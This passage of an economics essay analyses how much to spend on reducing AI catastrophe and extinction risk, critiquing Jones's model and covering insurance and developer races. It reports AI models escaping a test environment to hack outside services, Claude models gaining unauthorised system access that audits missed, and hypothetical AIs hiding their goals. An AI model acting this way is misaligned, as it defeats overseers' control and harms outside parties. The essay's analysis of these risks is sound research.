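If the loss is the outbreak, safer research is self-protection and the monitoring network is self-insurance, which limits the harm once people are infected. If the loss is extinction, both are self-protection, and either one alone cuts the risk from 1% to 0.5%. Once one is in place, adding the other cuts the risk by only another 0.25 percentage points, so spending on either weakens the case for spending on the other.

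Accidents with AI can develop in similar stages. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI now wants safeguards that quickly detect and contain its models' harmful actions, as a second layer of defence behind alignment (making the models pursue the goals people intend). Containing a failing system makes the accident less severe. If the system could otherwise have killed everyone, containing it also makes extinction less likely.

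| Measure | If the loss is a serious accident or attack | If the loss is extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Lowers probability | Lowers probability |
| Testing before release | Lowers probability, if the developer acts on the results | The same |
| Delaying training or release | Lowers probability, if the developer uses the time to improve safety | The same |
| Monitoring, containment and incident response | Mainly lower severity | Lower probability |
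| Pandemic defences | Mainly lower severity | Lower probability |
| Backup infrastructure | Lowers severity | Lowers probability, if it keeps some people alive |
| Refuges | Lower severity very little | Lower probability |

The last column shows why economists who study extinction rarely discuss self-insurance. In the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026), the probability of extinction rises with dangerous capability and falls with "defensive capacity", which for AI includes alignment research, testing, monitoring and institutions willing to slow deployment. These measures can reduce only the probability of extinction, because its severity is fixed.

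Testing lowers the probability of a catastrophe only if it finds the fault. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, admits that its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment as severe as its models showed in security incidents in 2026. It has since added tests for that behaviour, but says the most worrying behaviour is still difficult to identify before release.

### Measures that do both

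Some measures lower both the probability and the severity of the same loss. Shulman and Thornley recommend better methods for detecting engineered pathogens and tracing their makers, partly to deter attackers. Early detection also limits the damage if an outbreak happens anyway.

Kangoh Lee analysed such measures in 1998 and called them self-insurance-cum-protection. In his model, spending e lowers both p(e) and L(e), and a person maximises

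p(e)·u(w − e − L(e)) + (1 − p(e))·u(w − e).

Let Ann choose her best level of spending, and let Bea be more risk-averse, with utility k(u) on the same scale as before. Bea's net gain from spending a dollar more than Ann is

p*·u′(B)·[−L′(e*) − 1]·[k′(u(B)) − 1] + (1 − p*)·u′(G)·[1 − k′(u(G))].

The second term is positive, as it is for a burglar alarm. The first is also positive if spending another dollar reduces the loss by more than a dollar, because Bea is then richer in the bad state. In that case, she spends more than Ann whatever the probability of loss.

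If each extra dollar reduces the loss by less than a dollar, the first term is negative and the probability threshold applies again, but it is higher. Suppose Ann is risk-neutral and Bea has exponential utility with a × L = 4. The threshold is 23% for pure self-protection, 38% if each extra dollar also reduces the loss by 50 cents, and 75% if it reduces the loss by 90 cents.

Lee's condition is much easier to meet when a disaster would destroy a share of consumption instead of a fixed sum. If the disaster would destroy 90% of consumption, a programme that costs 1% leaves the survivors no poorer as long as it also cuts the loss to 89.9%. So a monitoring system bought mainly to prevent a survivable catastrophe needs to reduce the damage only slightly to remove the usual reason a very risk-averse person might refuse to pay for it.

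### Refuges and recovery plans

Self-insurance, such as food stocks and backup power grids, has no value after extinction because nobody is left to benefit from it. It can help only by keeping some people alive, in which case the catastrophe was not extinction.

Shulman and Thornley describe refuges as large, well-equipped shelters whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation. A refuge would save very few of the people alive today, but it could turn extinction into a catastrophe from which humanity recovers. It would then be self-protection against extinction, even though it does nothing to prevent the original disaster.

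This makes refuges hard to justify by the value of a statistical life alone. Shulman and Thornley use Toby Ord's estimates to derive a chance of about 1.85% per decade that nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or AI kills at least 5 billion people. A refuge for 10,000 people would then save at most 185 lives per decade on average. Saving those lives is worth about $2.2 billion at $11.8 million per life, the figure Shulman and Thornley take from the US Department of Transportation.

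Shulman and Thornley therefore rely on what citizens would pay out of concern for future generations. An average of $5 a year from each person in the United States would raise $1.65 billion a year, which they think is enough for extensive refuges.

How much a refuge helps also depends on whether the danger passes. Its occupants could wait for a pandemic to end or for the sky to clear after a nuclear war. But Shulman and Thornley describe an AI catastrophe in which systems conceal their goals until they can defeat any human response. Such systems might still be there when the occupants came out, or might find them first. Recovery plans have the same weakness, because they work only if survivors are free to carry them out.

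Late action is also less useful against AI than against slower dangers. The Australian Treasury lecture notes that late action can still save people from many environmental harms and some pandemics, but rarely from a sudden extinction event.

Measures that lower severity can help much more against the survivable catastrophes that Lashkari lists, such as mass unemployment. People who lose their income to automation can still use savings, public support or retraining.

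### The cost of delay

Developers can also lower the probability of a catastrophe by waiting. The main cost is lost output, which is part of e in the notation used here. Charles Jones treats output lost during the COVID-19 pandemic in the same way. He estimates that the United States lost about 4% of GDP at the pandemic's height to lockdowns and other measures against the virus, as Gilson (2026) reports.

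After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It reviewed each type of work before allowing that work to resume. It also paused some training for two weeks, including some for its Astra model, while it improved isolation and monitoring. Some larger training runs for future versions of Astra stayed on hold longer, but OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls.

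OpenAI said the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but put no figure on them. Some of the costs will continue. According to SmarterX, OpenAI's expanded safety monitoring will use roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

Anthropic's pause followed incidents in its own testing. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and a fourth incident during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that evaluates advanced AI. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. According to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026), the company wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated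 environments in which its models run.

Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing new features. The losses include the features they would otherwise have built. Not all of this is due to the summer pause, because Gizmodo reports that the reassignment began in early April, before Anthropic disclosed the incidents. Anthropic described the reassignment as part of a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research, where necessary.

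A short delay may cost society little. If it only postpones a stream of benefits by two weeks, then at a discount rate of 5% a year it lowers their total value by about 0.2%. The developer may lose far more if customers switch to a rival, but most of what it loses goes to the rival.

The benefit of delay is harder to judge, because postponing a danger doesn't by itself make it less likely. These pauses gave the companies time to install safeguards, which could lower the probability. But if competitors keep going, the world may reach the same danger at about the same time anyway. Jones describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each laboratory races because it expects the others to race regardless.

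Anthropic once committed to pausing training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it weakened that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). After its summer pause, Anthropic called for a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to coordinate its pace, Axios reports.

### Current spending on safety and resilience

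The best recent figures cover philanthropy. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders whose donations to AI safety total about $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. These totals include some money twice because some of the funders give to others on the list.

The increase is also less certain than it looks. More than half of the 2026 total is $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and that sum covers all catastrophic risks, not just AI. When Manifund updated the bulletin on November 1, Coefficient's public lists showed only about $287 million in 2026 grants from its two relevant funds, though the lists omitted some large grants, including one of $160 million. For 2025, Coefficient reported committing $351 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field.

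Government budgets come on top of this. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports £240 million for the UK AI Security Institute in the 2025 settlement. The institute says its Alignment Project, a research fund, awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of that money, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Other private funders also support the project, so adding these sums to the philanthropic total would count some donations twice.

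The largest gap in the data is how much AI companies themselves spend on safety. Epoch AI, a research institute, breaks down spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers into computing for research and development, other computing, staff and other costs, but does not list safety separately. To report safety spending, companies would have to decide how to classify work that makes a model both safer and more useful.

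Funders use "resilience" to mean prevention as well as self-insurance. Wojciech Zaremba runs the resilience programme at the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, he includes work to secure computer systems, keep AI models under human control and study AI's effects on young people. The programme's biological work aims to deny attackers dangerous materials, which lowers the probability of an outbreak, and to supply protective equipment and medical treatments, which lower its severity.

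In June 2026 the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, but by November it had not published a list of them. Zaremba also mentions $25 billion for the years ahead, which covers life sciences and curing disease as well as resilience.

Many defences that would limit an AI-enabled disaster are funded from public health and other budgets that long predate advanced AI. Shulman and Thornley put US spending on biosecurity at about $3 billion in 2019, much of it poorly suited to the most extreme threats. The ten-year programme they propose for the United States would spend about $300 billion on measures against biological threats and at most $10 billion on AI safety and governance. This gap reflects the price of the measures and doesn't show which would save more lives per dollar.

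### Whether insurers could reward safer developers

Insurance encourages self-protection if premiums fall when the insured party becomes safer. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing an accident that costs other people $1 billion, and must compensate them. Full cover at a fair price costs $20 million a year. If the insurer can verify a safeguard that halves the chance, the premium falls by $10 million a year, so the developer gains if the safeguard costs less than that.

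The reward shrinks when the damage exceeds what the developer could pay. Suppose it also has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, but its assets and insurance total only $100 billion. Halving that chance lowers the expected damage by $5 billion, but the expected compensation by only $50 million. A measure that instead limited the damage to $200 billion would not lower the compensation at all, because the claims would still exceed $100 billion. Premiums would therefore only weakly reward making such a disaster less likely, and would not reward making it less severe unless the damage fell below what the developer and its insurer could pay.

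The premium would include no charge for the risk of extinction, which nobody can insure. A law that required developers to carry more insurance could strengthen their incentive to reduce the risk of survivable disasters, but only up to the amount that insurers could pay. AI accidents also strain insurers' ability to pay if many customers run the same model, because a single fault could produce claims from all of them at once, as with the island's dam.

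Insurers would also struggle to set a fair price. The Australian Treasury lecture contrasts human extinction with house fires, which strike about one home in 300 each year and so give insurers plenty of data. Without such data, insurers would have to rely on inspections and tests, and Anthropic's own audits missed serious misalignment in its models. If premiums depend only on the safeguards insurers can check, developers have a reason to neglect the others.

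Insurance is more promising for smaller accidents, because insurers can learn from claims. If the faults that cause minor break-ins also cause major disasters, premiums that discourage break-ins would discourage disasters too. But if disasters arise from faults that produce no earlier claims, developers could qualify for low premiums for years without becoming any less likely to cause a disaster.

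## How much models recommend spending on AI safety, and how risk aversion changes it

Insurers can't charge developers for the risk of extinction, so governments need another way to decide how much to spend on reducing it. Jones (2025) gives the best-known estimate in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, treating the decision as a choice of self-protection. He concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases, and his central estimate is far higher. His calculation appears to leave out most of the cost of that spending. Including the full cost changes the answer for low risks but not for high ones. As before, figures without a named source are new calculations.

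### Jones's model

A typical person has income y, spends e of it on AI safety and consumes the rest. At the end of a period of about ten years, AI kills everyone with probability p(e). If it doesn't, she goes on to a future worth V in utility, which she discounts by a factor β. She maximises

u(y − e) + (1 − p(e))·β·V.

At her best level of spending,

u′(y − e) = −p′(e)·β·V.

The left side is the utility she gives up today by spending another dollar. The right side is the resulting drop in the probability of extinction, multiplied by the value of the future she would lose. Marginal utility after the catastrophe doesn't appear because, as in the earlier models of extinction, nobody would be alive to use the money.

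Jones rearranges the condition into a product of three numbers:

e/(y − e) = η·p(e)·W.

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, p(e) is the risk that remains, and W is the value of the future in years of present consumption. He thinks 0.01 is a plausible lower bound for η and takes 1% as a reasonable benchmark for the risk. US agencies value a life at about $10 million and average consumption is $56,000 a year, so W is roughly 180. Multiplying the three gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so he suggests that spending at least 1.8% of GDP could be optimal.

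For a fuller calculation he needs to say how the risk responds to spending. With income set to 1, he assumes

p(e) = p₀·[1 − m + m·exp(−b·e)],

where p₀ is the risk with no spending, m is the share of it that spending could ever remove, and b measures how well spending works. In his baseline p₀ is 1% and m is one half, so even unlimited spending would leave a risk of 0.5%. He sets b so that spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable risk. The curvature γ is 2. Because a 40-year-old will have only 30 of her 40 remaining years left when the danger arrives, he reduces the value of life by a quarter, and then discounts it by 1% a year. That brings W down from 180 to about 122.

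With these numbers the condition becomes

exp(6.93·e) = 4.23·(1 − e)^γ,

and the solution is 15.8% of GDP, every year for ten years. This would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The answer falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5% or if a life is worth $5 million, and to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the initial risk from 0 to 2%, the avoidable share from 0 to 100% and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. He also varied the effectiveness of spending and the length of the period. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs. In 33% it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. When he let the initial risk go up to 10%, average optimal spending rose to 20.7% of GDP.

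All of these figures come from the March 2025 draft. Jones still concludes in the abstract of the published chapter that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases. In January 2026, Gilson still reported an average slightly above 8% and zero spending in about a third of the runs.

### The cost of ten years' spending

A simple check casts doubt on the 15.8%. The baseline assumption in Jones's August 2025 slides is that spending a year's GDP reduces the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The United States has about 340 million people. Valuing each life at $10 million, a quarter-point reduction in everyone's risk of death is worth $8.5 trillion, while a year's GDP is about $31 trillion. The spending therefore costs more than three times its benefit, yet the model recommends spending more than one and a half years' GDP over the decade.

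The discrepancy seems to come from the units. Jones treats e as a share of ten years' income when he calculates how far spending lowers the risk, but when he calculates what the spending costs, he compares it with a future measured in single years of income. Someone who gives up 15.8% of her income for ten years loses 1.58 years' income, but the equation includes only 0.158. Including the full loss divides the 4.23 in the equation by ten. The result, 0.42, is less than one, so even the first dollar isn't worth spending.

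Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, and Lashkari both discuss the paper but don't raise this point. The table compares the two ways of counting, with the other baseline assumptions unchanged.

| Risk of extinction without spending | Share of GDP a year, Jones's equation | Share of GDP a year, all ten years charged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
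| 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |
| 20% | 46.2% | 23.2% |

If the spending is counted in all ten years, each amount Jones recommends applies to a risk ten times as large as the one he gave for it. Spending then becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%. In the simulations, where the risk never exceeds 2%, the recommended amount would be zero in more than four-fifths of the runs.

The rule of thumb has the same problem. Its 1.8% is a share of one year's consumption, or about 0.18% a year if people spread the spending over a decade. Jones's other back-of-the-envelope figure, 5% of GDP a year, does spread the sum properly. Jones starts with the $100,000 a person would pay to avoid a 1% risk of death, a little over one year's GDP per head, and divides it over twenty years. But the result measures what removing the entire risk would be worth to that person, and Jones acknowledges that it doesn't show how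 much of the risk the money could remove.

When Jones counts one future generation as large as today's population, and values each of its lives at twice that of a 40-year-old today, the spending he recommends rises from 15.8% to 29.5%. If the cost of all ten years is counted, it rises from zero to about 4.9%, which restores part of his conclusion.

### What happens when γ rises

The equation with a 10% risk and full costs is the same as Jones's equation with a 1% risk, so changing γ has the same effect in both. The curvature affects the equation only through the term (1 − e)^γ, which reflects how much more it hurts to give up a dollar after already giving up many.

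| | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP, life worth $10 million at every γ | 18.0% | 15.8% | 14.2% | 12.9% |
| Share of GDP, value of life rises with γ | 5.9% | 15.8% | 25.2% | 33.5% |

In the first row, a higher γ lowers spending only because it makes large sacrifices of consumption more painful, as in the earlier comparison of three catastrophes. The probability threshold has no effect here. Quadrupling γ cuts spending by less than a third, while halving the value of life cuts it by about half.

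The second row instead holds fixed the level of consumption below which life stops being worth living. With γ at 2 and a life worth $10 million, that level is about 18% of average consumption, or $10,000 a year. As γ rises, the utility gap between living at today's standard and being dead grows quickly relative to the value of a dollar. The implied value of a life is about $4 million when γ is 1, $32 million when it is 3 and over $120 million when it is 4, so spending rises steeply with γ.

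The first row is the better guide because it keeps the value of a life at the level people's own choices imply. The second row assumes that power utility holds down to $10,000 a year, and at a γ of 4 it gives a value of life far above the usual estimates.

Measuring dislike of the gamble on survival itself requires separating risk aversion from the wish for steady consumption, which neither row does. A person who dislikes such gambles might accept 38% of her possible future utility for certain in place of a coin toss between all of it and none. In the baseline with a 10% risk and γ still at 2, she would spend about 20.5% of income instead of 15.8%. Someone who would accept as little as 21% would spend about 27.5%. So what most people would call risk aversion raises spending here, while a higher γ, which economists usually call risk aversion, slightly lowers it.

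### Whether to take the gamble at all

Jones's earlier work on AI is better known for what sounds like the opposite result, that higher risk aversion makes society much more cautious. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper published in a journal the following year, Jones (2023) asks how far society should use a technology that speeds up growth but might kill everyone.

In the simple version that Lashkari sets out, society uses AI for T years. Consumption starts at c₀ and grows at a rate g, and each year brings a risk δ of extinction, which has a utility of zero. Society chooses T to maximise

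exp(−δT)·u(c₀·exp(gT)).

It should stop when

u(c)/(u′(c)·c) = g/δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. If AI raises growth to 10% a year and the risk is 1% a year, the right side is 10. Lashkari puts the value of a year of life at about six years' consumption today, so society should continue with AI until growth has raised that value to ten.

| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end, compared with today | Total risk accepted |
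|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2.4% |

Jones reports the same 33% for logarithmic utility (γ = 1), and a cutoff of 2% or less when γ is 2 or 3. Extra consumption stays attractive to people who are already rich when γ is 1, but when γ is 3 it soon becomes nearly worthless to them, as with Jones's example of a fourth flat-screen television. They would then rather have more years in which to enjoy what they have.

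In the earlier model, society chooses whether to take a gamble on higher consumption. In the later one, AI is coming anyway, and society chooses how much consumption to give up to improve its odds of survival. A person with a high γ won't risk her life to become richer, but she also dislikes becoming poorer to make her life safer.

If society makes AI safer by slowing its development, people mainly give up consumption they would have added to a higher standard of living, which someone with a high γ values little. If society funds the same safety with taxes, people give up consumption now, which that person values more. A higher γ is therefore a much better argument for delay than for a large safety budget.

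The argument for delay weakens if AI also saves lives. Jones finds that with a γ of 3, people would accept a 25% risk of extinction if AI halved mortality rates. They would be weighing the risk of dying from cancer against the risk of dying from AI, so the low value of extra consumption would no longer decide the choice. He adds that this holds even if society doesn't discount the future at all. But the result counts only the people who would live longer or die early, and leaves out the later generations that extinction, unlike cancer, would prevent.

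### How likely experts think extinction is

Because spending becomes worthwhile somewhere above 2% in the corrected baseline, much depends on which estimate of the risk one believes.

- In the largest survey, of more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI outlets, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, and the averages were above 10%. Jones cites it, and Katja Grace and colleagues published it in 2024.
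- Toby Ord put the existential risk from AI at 10% over the next century in 2020.
- Joseph Carlsmith put it at more than 10% before 2070, in a report from 2021.
- The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a 75% chance of catastrophe in its worked example of a race between developers at full speed. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, takes this as the upper end of a range that starts at 25%.

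These estimates cover different periods and different outcomes. Ord's 10% is about 1% a decade if spread evenly over a century. That matches Jones's baseline, which is too low to justify any spending in the corrected version. Shulman and Thornley put the risk close to Ord's but expect advanced AI sooner, which would concentrate the risk in fewer decades. They also call the AI estimates the most speculative of those they use, and note that in an earlier survey, small differences in wording changed researchers' answers by an implausible amount.

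Lashkari reports sharper criticism of the 2,500-person survey. The writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt considers it part of a well-funded campaign to spread panic. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, objects that many questions assume the viewpoint of people who already fear extinction. Respondents may also avoid answers near zero, which would raise the typical estimate of a very rare event.

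If people are neutral about risks to their lifetime utility, there is no probability of extinction at which a higher γ starts to reduce spending. If they dislike such risks, aversion to them starts to reduce spending at a threshold of about 28% for a person who would accept 21% of her future for certain. The threshold is lower for anyone more averse and never exceeds one half. Moderate aversion to lifetime risk therefore favours more spending when the remaining risk is 5% or 10%, but less when it is 75%, because someone facing that risk would probably lose the future anyway and would at least like to have enjoyed the present.

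For survivable catastrophes, it is less clear which side of the threshold the risk is on. With a γ of 2, the threshold was about 9% if a disaster would take a fixed 90% of wealth and about 1% if it would take 99%, so a 5% risk lies between the two. It isn't clear from surveys which threshold applies, partly because some of them combine extinction and permanent loss of human control in a single question. The threshold also applies to the risk that would remain after sensible spending, whereas experts give the risk they expect, given whatever they assume society will do about it.

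### How well spending works

The effectiveness of spending is the weakest part of Jones's calculation. Nobody has measured what share of the risk from AI a year's GDP would remove, or whether it would remove any. Jones set both the avoidable share of the risk and the effectiveness of spending at one half, then varied them to show how pessimistic one must be for spending to be pointless. In his equation, dividing either number by five reduces optimal spending to zero. If the equation counts the cost of all ten years of spending, optimal spending is zero even without such pessimistic assumptions.

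But a formula built around spending a full year's GDP is a poor guide to what the first few billion dollars would achieve. In his later slides, Jones calls a much smaller sum, $100 billion or a third of 1% of GDP, straightforward to justify. At $10 million a life, one year's spending on that scale would be worth its cost if it cut Americans' risk of extinction by 0.003 percentage points (from 1% to 0.997%, say). His formula gives a cut of only about 0.001 points, so his baseline doesn't justify spending $100 billion. A programme that began with the most promising research could easily reduce risk three times as much per dollar as the average over $31 trillion of spending. It could also achieve nothing, if the money goes to work that would have happened anyway.

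Shulman and Thornley test whether particular measures pass a cost-benefit test, which avoids having to guess the effect of such huge sums. Combining Ord's estimates, they put the chance of a global catastrophe from AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war at 17% or more over a century. They calculate that an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one of these in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. Valuing a life at $11.8 million, their proposed programme of about $310 billion would break even if it lowered that 1% chance by 0.008 percentage points. Most of that money is for biological threats, and the part for AI is less than a thousandth of what Jones's 15.8% would cost over a decade.

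They also argue that the interests of people alive today are enough to justify government action on this scale, even if governments place no value on future generations. Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner likewise concluded in 2025 that a typical person would devote very large resources to avoiding extinction by AI, even when its probability is low. In some of their scenarios, that person would prefer that nobody build the technology.

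*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) assumes that safety work is far more effective than Jones does. In its model, a single developer divides its computing power among customers, research that makes AI more capable and research that makes it safer. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the danger at every later stage. Moving computing power from customers to safety gives up the equivalent of about two months of customer services and cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. In Jones's model, it takes a year of national output to lower the probability by a quarter of one percentage point.

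Gan fitted his model to the AI Futures Project's judgement of how much a strict safety regime would help, and he presents the numbers as a scenario. The gap between the two models therefore comes from their assumptions, and neither model is based on experiments. Still, the gap shows why share of GDP is a poor way to frame the choice. Lashkari puts all AI investment at about 1% of US GDP, so a safety budget of 15.8% would be about sixteen times as large. Computing power, skilled researchers and time would run out long before that much money could be spent.

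In Gan's model, safety work can take computing power from customers or from research, which delays development. If customers can use the computing power that research no longer needs once development finishes, delay loses a lot, and it is better to take the power from customers. If they can't, it is better to slow research. Slower research also gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate before each new level of capability, but it prolongs exposure to the systems already in use.

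### Using the value of life for extinction

Estimates of the value of a life come from small risks, such as those of a dangerous job. Scaling them up from a risk of one in ten thousand to one in a hundred assumes that people would pay a hundred times as much to avoid the larger risk. Willingness to pay can't keep growing in proportion to risk for long, because $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk is already more than a year's income per head. Jones's equation partly accounts for this, because each further dollar spent reduces welfare more as consumption falls.

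Chevalier worries instead that people may not value humanity's survival at the sum of what they would each pay to survive. She compares AI with asteroids, which could also kill everyone, and notes that one country's defence against them protects all the others. She estimates that the United States spent about $3 billion in total on planetary defence after 2015, which halved a risk of 2.4 in a million a year. Over ten years, that lowers each American's risk by about 1.2 in 100,000. The spending therefore implies a value of roughly $0.75 million per life, compared with the $7.5 million Jones uses for the same horizon.

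Chevalier says this calculation is rough, and it assumes that more money would have bought more safety at the same price. If the first $3 billion bought the only useful programme available, the low cost per life shows that the programme was a bargain, but doesn't show the most that Americans would have paid. A 2023 survey also suggests they might have paid more, since 60% of American adults thought asteroid defence should be NASA's top priority. Chevalier suggests that people may care a great deal about extinction but be unable to judge whether governments spend enough on very unlikely events. Judging this would be harder still for AI, because the probability itself is disputed.

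*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) makes the more basic objection that models like Jones's assume a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would harm people. The paper instead tries to predict such an AI's behaviour with economic theory. If the AI might have reasons to leave people alone, the probability of extinction is lower than the probability that developers fail to control it. The objection changes only p₀ in Jones's equation.

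### Developers who bear only part of the loss

The models so far assume that one typical person pays for safety and receives all the benefit. But developers make many of the decisions, and most of the people who would die are neither their owners nor their customers. Suppose a developer's owners would lose $1 trillion in a catastrophe that killed every American. If each life is valued at $10 million, a safeguard that cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points would be worth $340 billion to the population, but $100 million to the owners as shareholders. The owners would also be protecting their own lives, but there are few of them. Even if extreme risk aversion multiplied the owners' valuation by a hundred, it would be only 3% of the value to the population.

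In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), firms are so small that each owner treats the shared risk as given when deciding how much AI to install. Owners' risk aversion affects how much they invest, because they may give extra weight to what their shares would pay after a disaster. But it gives them no reason to make the disaster less likely, because each believes that nothing she does could change the risk. In practice, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have weak incentives to prevent harms that fall on others, and those that invest heavily in safety may lose ground to faster rivals.

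The risk taken also depends on who decides. In Jones's earlier model, people with a γ of 1 accept a 33% risk of extinction, and Jones wonders in his slides whether entrepreneurs are just not very risk-averse. Shulman and Thornley point out that the developers who most underestimate the danger are the most likely to release a dangerous system. If any one developer can cause a catastrophe, the caution of the average citizen, or even of the average developer, offers little protection.

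Developers might still slow down in their own interest, since a catastrophe would end their profits. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, and the risk rises as the leader moves further beyond the level that safety research can handle. Under some conditions, both firms pause without government intervention, provided they are equally advanced and not too far past that level. Beyond a certain point, they race. Racing can still occur even when safety research progresses almost as fast as the maximum speed of development.

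Gan tries to measure why AI developers race. In his model, three developers take 18 months to go from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen this to 69 months and lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. The developers race because they discount the future, because each bears only part of the danger it adds, and because arriving early helps a developer win the market. If Gan first removes the contest for the market, more than 90% of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule disappears, or 69% when he starts from a full-speed risk of 25%. Both shares are smaller if he first removes the developers' neglect of each other's losses. Averaged over the two orders, they are 65% and 44%.

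His results depend on assumed speeds and the AI Futures Project's risk judgements. When the whole period lasts less than about 13 months, or the full-speed risk is below about 12%, he finds no strength of competition that reproduces the assumed behaviour.

In this model, spending on safety alone lowers the risk much less than slowing down together. Requiring every developer to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, five times the baseline share, lowers the risk from 75% to 54%. A single developer that slows down achieves only part of what a common rule would, because its rivals slow only partway. Chevalier warns of a similar problem between countries. If the United States pays to reduce the risk, others may rely on its efforts, and poorer countries, which value extra consumption more, may take more risk in response.

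Jones suggests taxing the specialised chips that developers use and spending the revenue on safety research. The tax would also slow development somewhat, but a developer would still gain by outpacing its rivals. In Gan's model, developers that published every finding at once would lose that gain and slow to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead and each would bear all the danger its research added. Gan concedes that real developers publish late and keep some work secret, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit the speed of development. Gan finds that audits could still lower the risk by improving safety work, but that each developer would gain as much as before from going faster.
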